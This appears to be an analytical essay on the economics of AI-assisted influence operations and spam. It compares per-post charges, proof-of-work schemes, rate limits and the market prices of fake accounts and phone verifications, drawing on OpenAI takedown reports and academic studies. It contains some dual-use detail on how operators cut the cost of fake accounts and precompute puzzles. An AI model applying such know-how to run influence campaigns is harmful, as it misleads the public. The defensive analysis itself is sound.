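AI companies' reports do not suggest that cheap text has made most operations much larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people fitting AI into work they already did, often using several companies' models at different stages. Some of that work is writing comments in bulk. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT in the first half of 2025 to write a post and then the replies to it. The operation also generated criticism of a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming the game had met a widespread backlash.

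The Russian institute that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 relied mainly on copying. OpenAI examined 36 articles attributed to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some of them under the wrong author's name. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the articles, and few people saw them. Their Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

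OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers the Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one. The Russians set up a research centre under an invented identity and recruited local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that those employees seem to have written much of the centre's published material. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and at least some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

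The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors, using ChatGPT to improve the drafts and cover letters. Between July 2025 and October 2026 they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They also generated comments in bulk, which got few likes, views or replies. If a network had charged a dollar per article, the operation would have paid about $100 in fifteen months.

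Another Russian case gives the clearest evidence that the text is a small part of what an operator needs. A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The tweets cost practically the same to write, so the audience each account already had probably accounts for most of the difference.

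OpenAI can observe only its own customers, so its reports miss operators who run open models privately, and those are the most likely to post on a very large scale. It also has an interest in showing that it catches offenders and that they gain little from its products. Its reports are therefore better evidence of how operators use ChatGPT than of how much propaganda is now written with AI.

### When a charge would hurt

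Influence operations have finite budgets, and a charge per post makes more difference when posts are cheaper to produce. The table applies the budget rule to Musser's cost estimates.

| How the posts are written | Cost per post | Posts removed by a charge of 0.1 cents | Posts removed by a charge of 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 44 cents | 0.2% | 2% |
| Model with a reviewer, 75% of drafts usable | 13 cents | 0.8% | 7% |
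| Model alone, highest estimate | 2.4 cents | 4% | 29% |
| Model alone, lowest estimate | 0.06 cents | 63% | 94% |

A charge per message that would hardly affect hired writers could therefore stop most of the posts from an operator who floods a network with unreviewed text. Musser thinks full automation suits distraction campaigns, where the quality of each post doesn't matter, and these campaigns also need the most posts. AI could make such operations more sensitive to a price per message, particularly if groups of AI agents come to run thousands of accounts without human writers.

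Even if the network charged one cent per post, an operator with a language model could publish more than it could with hired writers. With $10,000, it could buy about 23,000 posts from writers at 44 cents each. If a model writes posts for one cent each, the same money covers 500,000 posts, including the network's charge. That is half as many as without the charge, but about 22 times as many as the writers would produce.

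Who has to pay also matters. At a tenth of a cent per post, a Venezuelan who posts 350 times a day to earn an activity award would owe 35 cents a day, or more than $10 a month. That might be enough to stop someone who does the work for groceries, unless the government covered the cost. Such a person is closer to a spammer than the sponsor is, because they compare what a day's posting earns with what it costs them.

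Some people post political content purely for money, without a sponsor. In 2016 young people in Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, ran websites of invented pro-Trump stories because American readers clicked on them and the advertisements paid well. X's payments for engagement similarly reward people who provoke arguments. Like spammers, these publishers need their income to cover their costs, so a charge per post could drive them out. Their posts may look just like a foreign government's, and a charge could remove much of a network's political junk while state-funded accounts kept posting.

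## Proof-of-work: making each message cost computation

Charging for each message requires someone to collect the money, and an open network has no owner to do it. Proof-of-work makes senders spend computing time instead. Dwork and Naor set out the idea in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1993), first presented at a conference in 1992, after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They didn't want to charge real money because they thought a note between friends shouldn't cost as much as a postage stamp.

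### How the puzzle works

Dwork and Naor needed a calculation that takes, say, ten seconds to do and a hundredth of a second to check. Doing a thousand of these calculations also had to take about a thousand times as long as doing one.

One simple proof-of-work puzzle uses square roots. The sender gets a number x and a large prime number p, and has to find a number y whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by p. If p is 23 and x is 13, then 6 is an answer, because 36 divided by 23 leaves 13. With a prime of 1,024 binary digits, finding y takes roughly a thousand multiplications or more, but the recipient can check it with one.

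The sender's computer calculates x by joining the message's text, the time and the recipient's address, and running them through a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, but nobody can predict that number without doing the calculation. The recipient's mail program repeats the hash to check the answer, and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is too old. Since the text and the address both go into the hash, each solution works for only one message to one person, so a spammer with a million recipients has to solve a million puzzles.

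Dwork and Naor allowed some exceptions. People could accept mail from regular correspondents without a puzzle, and a central authority with a secret shortcut could quickly solve the puzzles for approved bulk mail, for a fee.

Adam Back proposed Hashcash in 1997 without knowing of the earlier work. It needs no authority, and its puzzles have no shortcut. In *Hashcash*, Back (2002) explains that the sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the date and a number it can change freely, then checks whether the result begins with enough zeros in binary. If not, it changes the number and tries again. When the puzzle requires d zeros, each try has a 1 in 2^d chance of succeeding, so the sender needs 2^d tries on average. Twenty zeros take about a million tries, and each further zero doubles the work.

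The recipient computes one hash and counts the leading zeros. This takes the same small amount of computation however hard the puzzle was, according to Debian's manual page for the Hashcash program. The sender's time depends partly on luck, and about one message in twenty takes more than three times the average.

The recipient also keeps a list of used solutions, to stop anyone reusing one, and deletes entries once their dates have expired. But Hashcash doesn't hash the text of the message, so a sender can solve puzzles before writing anything. Back warned that a determined attacker could take a year to prepare solutions that all become valid on the same day. He suggested adding something to the puzzle that nobody could know in advance, such as that week's winning lottery numbers.

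The idea of proof of work is older than its name. In *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols* (1999), Jakobsson and Juels formally defined it as the sender showing that they have done a certain amount of computation within a given time.

### How hard the puzzle has to be

A puzzle is useful against spam only if some level of difficulty makes spamming unprofitable without burdening legitimate senders. Laurie and Clayton tried to find that level for email in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004). They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt.

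A spammer who bought computers would have paid about $1 a day to run each suitable PC: 50 cents for the machine, spread over a thousand days, 25 cents for electricity, and at most 25 cents for the connection. Spammers charged their clients around 0.005 cents per email, so each machine had to send 20,000 a day to cover its costs. If each email required a puzzle that took a little over four seconds to solve, a machine could not send that many.

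However, spammers could respond by raising their prices. They had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers could afford that again. If 0.003% of recipients bought something, an advertiser would need to make $33 on each sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents per email, a machine sending 2,000 emails a day earns $2, half of which is profit. A spammer with a hundred machines would make a profit of $100 a day, about what Laurie and Clayton thought a serious spammer would want. The limit therefore had to be 2,000 emails per machine per day, or 43.2 seconds of work for each email.

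Many spammers don't buy computers, though, because they can hijack other people's. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and aimed for one spam email to every hundred legitimate ones. The world sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so each hijacked machine could send 250. To hold it to that limit, each email would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. Allowing only one spam email per thousand legitimate ones would lower the limit to 25 a day, fewer than the average legitimate user's computer was sending.

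Spammers can buy fast machines while other people use what they have, so the gap between the limit of 2,000 and the average of 60 is smaller than it looks. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003), in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, designed puzzles whose solving time depends on memory speed, which varies much less between computers than processor speed does. Even so, an old television set-top box took about four times as long as a good workstation. Allowing for that factor, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the spam limit was 8 times ordinary use. For hijacked machines, they put the gap at about 4 times without adjusting for speed, since spammers would hijack slow computers as well as fast ones.

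They then checked the limits against the email that about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider sent on one weekday.

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Gap between average use and the limit | About 8 times | About 4 times |
| Legitimate users hindered, counting by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
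| Legitimate users hindered, counting by hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while many people turn on their computer just before sending email. The limits come to 83 and 11 emails an hour when spread over 24 hours.

Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email would not work. They had hoped for a difference of many orders of magnitude between what honest people and spammers could do, but they found a narrow gap. Their sample covers one provider on one day, and their count of hijacked machines is a guess based on virus outbreaks, but correcting moderate errors in these figures would not widen the gap enough for the scheme to work.

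### Charging suspicious senders more

Laurie and Clayton assume that everyone solves the same puzzle. Liu and Camp's *When Proof of Work Works* (2006) proposed harder puzzles for senders with a bad record. Its figures come from an earlier version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, which put a machine's cost at $1.75 a day and the first puzzle at 50 seconds but had the same 346-second puzzle.

In Liu and Camp's scheme, a new sender has to do 350 seconds of work for each email. After 14 emails without any detected spam, the work drops to 10 seconds. If a filter later catches the sender spamming, the next 14 emails require 350 seconds each again. They simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. Spammers did an average of 349 seconds of work per email, and legitimate senders did 52 seconds.

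Honest senders do five times the minimum work on average because each mistake by the filter affects 14 emails. An honest sender gets through an average of 99 emails between mistakes, then must do 350 seconds of work for each of the next 14, so about 12% of honest email requires the longer computation. Cutting the penalty to ten emails lowers the average to about 42 seconds per email. The work required of spammers hardly depends on the quality of the filter. In a version that required either 20 or 370 seconds per email, spammers still had to do an average of 348 seconds of work per email when the filter caught only 60% of spam.

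An average of 42 to 52 seconds is no improvement on the 43.2-second puzzle that Laurie and Clayton rejected, although most emails here take only 10 seconds. The scheme's advantage is that it can make spammers compute for almost six minutes per email without requiring the same of everyone else. Liu and Camp acknowledged that their model assumes everybody adopts proof-of-work at once.

Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested in 2007 that mail servers could do without records of senders and require proof of work only for messages that a spam filter flags as suspicious. If the filter were right 99.9% of the time and each flagged message required an hour of computation, a legitimate email would take 3.6 seconds of computation on average, and a spam message about a thousand times as much. A legitimate message that was wrongly flagged would arrive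 late, whereas deleting suspicious mail would lose it.

Neither proposal changed email much. Liu noted in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, a 2007 journal version of the reply, that few had adopted proof-of-work against spam.

Both schemes also depend on a filter that can recognise bad messages, and propaganda has few features a filter can recognise. Under Liu and Camp's rules, an account that begins with 14 posts about football would do 4,900 seconds of work, or about 82 minutes. At a dollar per machine per day, that costs less than six cents. From then on, the account would do 10 seconds of work per post, like any honest user.

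### Four million emails and ten thousand posts

The dollar cost of a puzzle is the daily cost of a machine multiplied by the fraction of the day the machine takes to solve it. If the machine costs $1 a day and the puzzle takes 43.2 seconds, each message costs a twentieth of a cent.

A small spam business that sends 4 million emails a day at 0.005 cents each earns $200 a day. With the puzzle in place, it would need 2,000 machines, which cost $2,000 a day, so it would have to close or charge its clients far more. An influence operation that publishes 10,000 posts would need one machine for five days, which costs $5. If it pays hired writers Musser's average of 44 cents a post, the writing costs $4,400, and the puzzles add about 0.1%. Even the six-minute puzzle would add only $40, or just under 1%.

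Computers are much faster than in 2004, but a network could make the puzzle harder until solving it again took an ordinary machine 43.2 seconds. If a machine costs $5 a day in 2026, a deliberately high assumption that favours the defence, the spammer would pay $10,000 a day and the influence operation $25 in total, about 0.6% of what it pays its writers.

Specialised hardware matters much more than prices do. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) estimates that it can give an attacker an advantage of between a thousand and ten million times on hash puzzles.

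| | Spammer: 4 million emails, earning $200 | Influence operation: 10,000 posts, costing $4,400 to write |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine at $1 a day (2004) | $2,000 | $5 |
| Ordinary machine at $5 a day (assumed for 2026) | $10,000 | $25 |
| Hardware 1,000 times as efficient as that | $10 | 2.5 cents |

In the last row, spamming is profitable again. The network could compensate by making the puzzle a thousand times harder, but then a person with an ordinary computer would have to wait 12 hours to send a message. The influence operation could afford its puzzles in every row.

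The mathematician John D. Cook explains in *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) that such puzzles are meant to block only "cheap robots". Some propaganda bots are cheap, and at Musser's lowest estimate for unreviewed AI-written posts, a puzzle costing 0.05 cents would remove about 45% of those posts. But an operator with efficient hardware could avoid nearly all of that cost.

The delay wouldn't deter most operators either. Ten thousand posts take one ordinary machine five days, and an operator planning for an election has months. If the network used Hashcash without Back's lottery numbers, a single machine running for a year could store 730,000 solutions and use them all on polling day.

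### Optional puzzles on Nostr

Nostr is the only one of the four open networks described earlier with a published proof-of-work standard for public posts. A Nostr post's identifier is a hash of its contents. Nostr's *NIP-13* lets the author add a number to the post and keep changing it until the identifier begins with enough zeros, as in Hashcash. The hash includes the text of the post, which Hashcash's does not, so the author has to write the post before solving the puzzle.

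The author should also state how many zeros they were aiming for. Otherwise a spammer could solve millions of easy puzzles and sometimes meet a harder target by luck. If a reader requires 40 zeros on replies, the reader's app can reject a reply that has 40 zeros but a stated target of 30.

The standard is optional, so relay operators and app developers decide whether to require any work. The identifier doesn't depend on the author's signature, so an author can pay someone else to solve the puzzle instead of computing it on a phone. This saves battery, but it also lets an influence operation buy solutions without owning special hardware. It isn't clear how cheap those solutions could get. The Nostr user provoost thought it unlikely that Bitcoin mining chips could solve Nostr's puzzles, since the chips take input in a different format, but left the question open.

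### Burning money instead

If people can buy solutions, a network could skip the computation and ask for proof that they have spent money. *The Price of Attention* (Voegtlin, 2025) proposes this for Nostr. Voegtlin objects to puzzles because Nostr users' devices differ so much in computing power. He also objects to relays charging their users directly, because other relays can't verify that anyone paid.

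In Voegtlin's scheme, a user who wants to publish a post decides how much money to attach to it and pays a notary, a new kind of service. The notary combines many payments into one Bitcoin transaction and gives the money to Bitcoin's miners, the people whose computers process its transactions. The transaction contains one hash covering the whole batch, which lets the notary produce a short proof of how much it gave the miners for each post. Relays and readers each set a minimum and ignore posts below it, though readers can waive the minimum for people they follow.

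A one-dollar payment costs the same from a phone as from a data centre, so charging money removes the advantage of efficient hardware. It also creates problems, some of which Voegtlin points out. A dishonest notary could keep the money, and miners would have a reason to spam relays that don't charge, because that would push more users to pay.

A cent per post would barely affect a state sponsor that pays writers, but a student who posted thirty times a day would owe $9 a month. Voegtlin's scheme also lets anyone attach money to someone else's post to make it more visible, so a sponsor could pay to promote posts by real people who already agree with it instead of writing its own.

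Earlier that year, moonsettler had argued on a Bitcoin developers' forum, in *The Spam problem of Bitcoin and Unpermissioned Broadcast Networks in general*, that a cost per post won't deter spammers who gain more from each post than ordinary people gain from sharing their thoughts. Gregory Maxwell, a longtime Bitcoin developer, replied that most Nostr messages are worth next to nothing to the people who send them, so the network can't charge more than that. But in Bitcoin, he thought, high fees drove away people who wanted cheap data storage. They failed against people who created tokens to sell, because those people benefited from space being scarce.

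Proof-of-work keeps out whoever values a post least. A paid propagandist's sponsor usually values a post more than someone chatting about their day does, so the requirement tends to deter ordinary users first.

### Where puzzles do help

Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, has used puzzles since August 2023 to protect onion services, which are websites that people can reach only through Tor. An attacker can take an onion service offline by flooding it with connection requests, because each one makes the server do a lot of work. Other websites can limit requests from each internet address, but onion services can't because Tor hides those addresses.

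When a Tor onion service has too many requests, it publishes a suggested amount of effort and a random value that visitors' software uses to construct a puzzle. Visitors can choose to do more work than suggested, and the service answers the requests with the most effort first. If nobody is attacking, the suggested effort is zero and visitors don't have to do anything. The random value expires after about two hours, so an attacker can't prepare solutions months ahead. *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023), on Tor's blog, gives a starting time of 5 to 30 milliseconds per solution, rising to about a minute in a heavy attack.

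To block a service, an attacker has to keep doing more work per request than its visitors, who each need to get through only once. According to the Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ*, a service takes 250 requests a second from the queue by default. To shut out visitors willing to do a minute's work, an attacker would need 250 solutions a second, each taking a minute of processor time. That would keep about 15,000 processors busy throughout the attack.

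Kadianakis, Perry and colleagues (2020), in *A First Take at PoW Over Introduction Circuits*, hoped their puzzles would defeat both an amateur with one computer and an attacker with 500 hijacked machines, which they priced at $400. But they didn't think puzzles alone could stop an attacker with 100,000 hijacked machines, priced at about $36,000.

Tor's developers also address the worry that attackers will solve puzzles with stolen computing power. Criminals could use hijacked machines to mine cryptocurrency or sell access to them, so they give up possible income by using them on puzzles. Laurie and Clayton had expected victims not to notice puzzles running in the background, but the Tor Project points out that people do investigate when a laptop's fan never stops or a phone gets hot.

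There is little evidence of how well the defence works in practice because, as the Tor Project says, attacks that don't happen are hard to count. Some operators trust it. SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents from whistleblowers, now turns it on by default in new installations, according to its *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface*. But in *Onions Got Puzzled*, Lee, Kim and Kang (2025) found that an attacker could raise the difficulty for all visitors without noticeably congesting the service, making an onion service largely unusable for a couple of dollars an hour. They traced the weakness to a trade-off in the design, since better protection against congestion makes it easier for attackers to inflate the difficulty.

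Adaptive puzzles of this kind could protect a Nostr relay from someone trying to overload it, but they would do little against an influence operation, because a propaganda account doesn't need to crowd out other users. Like a visitor who needs to get through only once, its operator is willing to wait a minute.

### Keeping fake accounts to a minority

Puzzles can also limit the number of fake accounts, instead of messages. Gupta, Saia and Young study this in *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (2020). Resource burning means using up something valuable, such as computing time, in a way that others can verify, only to prove something to them. If every account has to do it, one person running a thousand accounts has to burn a thousand times as much.

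Simple versions are wasteful, since honest users together have to burn at least as much as the attacker. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, describe a cheaper method. A newcomer's puzzle gets harder when many accounts have joined recently, so an attacker who creates thousands at once drives up the price for the later ones. After enough accounts have joined or left, everyone has to solve a puzzle again or leave. If the attacker burns T an hour and J honest users join each hour, the honest users together burn roughly

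√(T × J) + J

Ignoring constant factors, if an attacker solves a million puzzles an hour while 100 honest people join, the honest users would have to solve about 10,000 puzzles, or 1% as many as the attacker. Fake accounts remain a minority as long as the attacker controls only a limited share of the network's computing power.

This guarantee is valuable when computers have to agree by voting, as in a shared ledger, because the voting methods fail only when fake accounts reach a large share, typically a third. It is less useful for public discussion, where some simulations suggest that a few per cent can be enough to change the course of an online debate. In a network with 100,000 real accounts, a limit of one third would allow almost 50,000 fake ones, and even a limit of 5% would allow more than 5,000.

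An operator can also use a fake account for as long as it lasts, so the computation for a single entrance puzzle is spread over months of posting. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier analyses covered what share of a resource the attacker controls, but not what it costs to maintain influence over time. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) argues that an attacker who has bought enough hardware can reuse it for many identities at almost no extra cost.

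*Beyond Identity Creation* proposes that each account complete a new calculation in every period to stay active. The steps must be done one after another, so adding processors doesn't speed up the calculation. Its starting point depends on the account, so two accounts can't share a result. This design reduces the advantage of specialised hardware from at least a thousand times to an estimated 28 times.

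Suppose each account had to spend ten minutes of every hour on such a calculation. One processor could then support six accounts, so an operator with 600 accounts would need 100 processors. At a dollar a day each, the processors would cost about $36,500 a year, roughly 0.3% of Project Lakhta's annual budget. Every honest user's phone would also have to run the calculation for ten minutes of every hour.

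## Rate limits and the price of an account

A rate limit asks nothing of an ordinary user's phone. The server counts what each sender does and refuses anything over a set number.

Many servers enforce rate limits with a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Every post uses a token, and the server refuses posts while the bucket is empty. Suppose the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains one every ten minutes. Someone who has been offline all day can post 20 times in a row during a football match, but then has to wait ten minutes for each further post. Over the long run, the account can't average more than 144 posts a day. An account that posts once an hour never comes near the limit.

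A server can apply a rate limit to each account, each internet address or each server that sends it messages. Bot operators can get round a limit per account by using more accounts. A limit per address catches a hundred accounts run from one computer, but it may also catch a hundred students who share a university's connection. Limits per server matter on open networks because anyone who runs a server can create as many accounts on it as they like.

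### What Bluesky and Mastodon allow

According to Bluesky's *Rate Limits*, each account on the company's own data servers gets 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day. Creating a record, such as a post, a like or a follow, uses three points, changing a record uses two and deleting it uses one. An account can therefore create up to 1,666 records an hour and 11,666 a day. The company looked at its most active human users when choosing these numbers, and expects the limits to affect only very busy bots, such as those that follow everybody on the network.

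| | Bluesky | Mastodon (default settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Each account | 1,666 new records an hour, 11,666 a day | 300 requests in five minutes |
| Each internet address | 3,000 requests and 100 new accounts in five minutes | 300 requests in five minutes, 5 new accounts in half an hour |
| Each newly connected server | 1,500 events an hour, 10,000 a day, and 5 new accounts a second | None listed |

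The Mastodon figures come from Mastodon's *Rate limits* page, last updated in 2022. They can differ between servers, according to *General information*, the guide to the Mastodon.py programming library.

Bluesky's published rate limits allow a single account to publish 10,000 posts in a day, although Bluesky has separate rules against bulk activity and its moderators would probably notice. The limit for new servers is tighter. It applies to everything a server sends to Bluesky's relay, so an operation with 10,000 posts a day would just fit on one new server, while a spammer with 4 million would need 400. Bluesky will raise the limit for growing servers that ask, and anyone else who runs a relay can choose a different one.

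The effect of a per-address limit depends on the price of an address. Tor limits the number of relays at each IP address to make it expensive for one party to run a large share of the network. The limit was two until February 2023, then four, and eight from the end of June that year. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) calculates how raising the limit from two to eight changed the cost of running a quarter of the relays that store Tor's listings of onion services. An attacker would have needed 938 relays, which required 469 addresses under the limit of two and 118 under the limit of eight. The higher limit made the attack 8% to 72% cheaper, with the largest saving if an address costs far more than running a relay.

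### A limit is only as strong as the price of another account

Suppose an operator wants to publish M posts a day on a network that allows k posts per account. The operator needs M / k accounts at any one time. If an account costs a and lasts T days before the network removes it, keeping one in service costs a / T a day. The daily bill is

(M / k) × (a / T)

If a network limits each account to 50 posts a day, and accounts cost 10 cents each and last ten days, a propaganda operator who publishes 10,000 posts a day needs 200 accounts and pays $2 a day for them. A spammer who sends 4 million posts a day needs 80,000 accounts and pays $800 a day, four times the $200 that the small spam business in the proof-of-work example earned. Hired writers would charge the propaganda operator $4,400 for the day's posts, so the accounts add less than 0.05% to the cost.

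Dividing the bill by M gives the cost per post, a / (k × T), which is 0.02 cents here. A rate limit therefore works like a small charge per message, and it separates spammers from sponsors in the same way. The spammer earns 0.005 cents per message, so it breaks even only if each account sends 2,000 messages, rather than 500, before the network removes it.

The formula assumes that operators use every account up to the limit, but propaganda operators have good reason not to, because an account that posts 50 times a day about the same war looks strange. If each invented person posts twice a day, 10,000 daily posts take 5,000 accounts, which cost $50 a day. Since the number of accounts now depends on how often a plausible person posts, the network could cut the limit from 50 posts to five without affecting this operator, although many honest people would reach the new limit.

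Removing accounts sooner has a larger effect. If accounts last one day instead of ten, the first operator's bill rises from $2 to $20 and the spammer's from $800 to $8,000. If the network removes every account right after its first post, the operator needs a new account for every post. At 10 cents an account, 10,000 posts then cost $1,000 in accounts, which adds 23% to the cost of the writers' wages. This is the most that the price of an account can add, but it would raise the cost of a post to more than 160 times its original level for someone publishing unreviewed AI text at Musser's lowest estimate of 0.06 cents a post.

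An account can like a post or follow another account only once, so 10,000 fake likes on one post take 10,000 accounts, however high the rate limit. But those accounts can like other posts the next day, and someone who sells likes can spread the cost of the accounts over hundreds of customers.

### Why a network can't just count people

All of this matters only because a network can't tell, without outside help, that 200 accounts belong to one person. Douceur showed this in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that gave this kind of attack its name, for computers that know each other only through messages and have no trusted authority to confirm that each identity is a different party. Two identities can then prove they are separate only by simultaneously doing work that one party couldn't do alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle within the same minute.

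A network can't reliably show that accounts belong to different parties by giving each one a minute to solve a computational puzzle. An attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest device can solve a thousand puzzles in that minute and pass as a thousand parties. If the network tests newcomers at different times, even one ordinary computer can create any number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another.

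Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs 100 members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has 100 accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they want. If members test newcomers at different times, an attacker can also present a different identity to each group of 100. In a network with 10,000 honest members, one weak computer could get 100 identities accepted this way.

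Douceur concluded that a network without an authority can prevent one party from posing as many only under three conditions. All parties must have nearly the same resources. Everyone must test all identities at the same time. Where members vouch for newcomers, each newcomer must need more vouchers than there are dishonest parties in the whole system. He thought no large network could realistically meet these conditions.

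The proof is about whether one party can pose as many, and doesn't cover how much that costs. Many systems keep the cost high by relying on a central authority that they don't run. Douceur's example is software that identifies computers by their internet addresses, which central bodies assign. He warned that a change in how addresses work could unintentionally undermine such software. Phone verification also relies on an outside authority, since telephone companies issue the numbers to which the network texts a code.

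### What a verified phone number costs

Sellers in a large market offer ways around phone verification, such as receiving a verification text on a customer's behalf. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured how cheap fake accounts are, using a year of prices for this service from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI).

The researchers found seventeen such sellers and considered the ten with the most web traffic. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, software collects prices and stock every day for more than 500 online services in almost every country. The index averages the prices, giving more weight to sellers with more verifications in stock. Four sellers supply the price data at any one time. The study covers July 2024 to July 2025. The index uses advertised prices, so it doesn't show how many verifications people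 bought.

The prices below are from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country | Average price | Service | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |

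Phone numbers from Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. Prices can vary just as much between services within one country. The Jerusalem Post reported that an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, told the newspaper that the costs were "absolutely trivial". One seller disputed the study's description of the market, saying that it had legitimate customers, including software testers and people protecting their privacy.

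Cheap verifications don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. They attribute much of the gap to the type of number. Many cheap numbers are virtual ones meant for businesses, which platforms now recognise and refuse, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

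The team also looked for signs of political buyers by comparing prices for eight large services in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, but prices for Facebook and Instagram accounts showed no link with elections. The researchers attribute this to the fact that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show their phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, a fake account registered in Russia can post about an American election and few readers will notice.

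That explanation is plausible, but the prices don't show who is buying. Scammers might also be busier before elections, and the researchers suspect that states mostly use their own equipment and contract out only some of the work. And the increase is tiny for anyone with a budget, since a 15% rise on a $1.02 WhatsApp account adds about $30 to the price of 200 accounts.

### What the verification price leaves out

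A usable account usually costs more than a single verification. If the seller charges for failed attempts and only 21% succeed, an American account costs $1.24 instead of 26 cents. Most sign-ups also need an email address, and some require a CAPTCHA. Maleki and colleagues put those two costs at about half a cent per account, using prices from 2013 and 2014. Operators may also have to pay to hide that all the accounts come from one place.

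Labour can cost more than all of that. Musser estimated the labour cost of replacing an account banned by an AI company at $6.84. If building a convincing fake person by hand costs the same and each account lasts ten days, maintaining 200 accounts costs about $137 a day, or 3% of what the writers cost.

Operators can also pay less than the advertised price, because one phone number can support several accounts. Maleki and colleagues compared two ways of verifying Google accounts, using the same decade-old prices. Each verification cost 14 cents, while a SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents but could support at least five accounts. Sixty accounts cost $8.74 when verified individually, but only $2.02 to $5.38 with shared SIM cards. Multiplying the verification price by the number of accounts would therefore have overestimated the cost to an operator sharing SIM cards by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With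 the Cambridge index's newer verification prices for the United States and Britain, and everything else unchanged, the factor is 1.2 to 4.3.

Raising the price of single verifications costs an honest person more but doesn't affect an operator who buys SIM cards. If SIM cards cost 42 cents, a limit of three accounts per number removes the operator's discount at no extra cost to an honest person with one account. If they cost 14 cents, only a limit of one account per number removes it, which would hurt people who keep a private account and a work account on one phone.

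The prices of ready-made accounts suggest that sellers share resources across accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, compared average prices on three markets in 2025. An Instagram account cost 0.8 euro cents, an X account 1.3, a Facebook account 8.6 and a Bluesky account 11.6, while one on VKontakte, a Russian network, cost 71.5. The X price is about 1.5 US cents, less than a sixth of the average price of verifying an X account. Sellers probably use each phone number several times or have cheaper ways to get accounts, and some of the accounts they sell may be of poor quality.

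The table applies the formula to these prices, again assuming 50 posts a day per account and a life of ten days.

| What an account costs | 10,000 posts a day | 4 million posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cents (ready-made X account) | $0.30 | $120 |
| 10 cents (average verification for X) | $2 | $800 |
| $1.24 (American number, 21% success, failures charged) | $25 | $9,920 |
| $4.93 (average Japanese verification) | $99 | $39,440 |

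Even at Japanese prices, accounts add only about 2% to the cost of 10,000 posts by hired writers. For the spammer, accounts that cost 1.5 cents each and last ten days come to $120 a day. That is less than the $200 the spam earns, so the rate limit no longer stops it. The spammer breaks even at 2.5 cents an account. But spam accounts rarely last ten days. The median account in the Chinese-language spam on X was active for 1.8 days, which would raise the bill to about $670 a day. Even against spam, the rate limit depends on accounts being removed quickly.

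### Buying likes from thirty thousand accounts

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also tested how platforms handle fake accounts that are already in use. Between September and November 2025 they set up 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 posts. They then paid ten sellers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers, using only non-political posts. For €252 they received about 17,600 comments, 37,800 likes, 16,000 shares and 27,700 views from 30,011 different fake accounts.

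Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of these accounts, up from 13% in 2024 and 20% in 2021. However, the average gives equal weight to seven very different platforms.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
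| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
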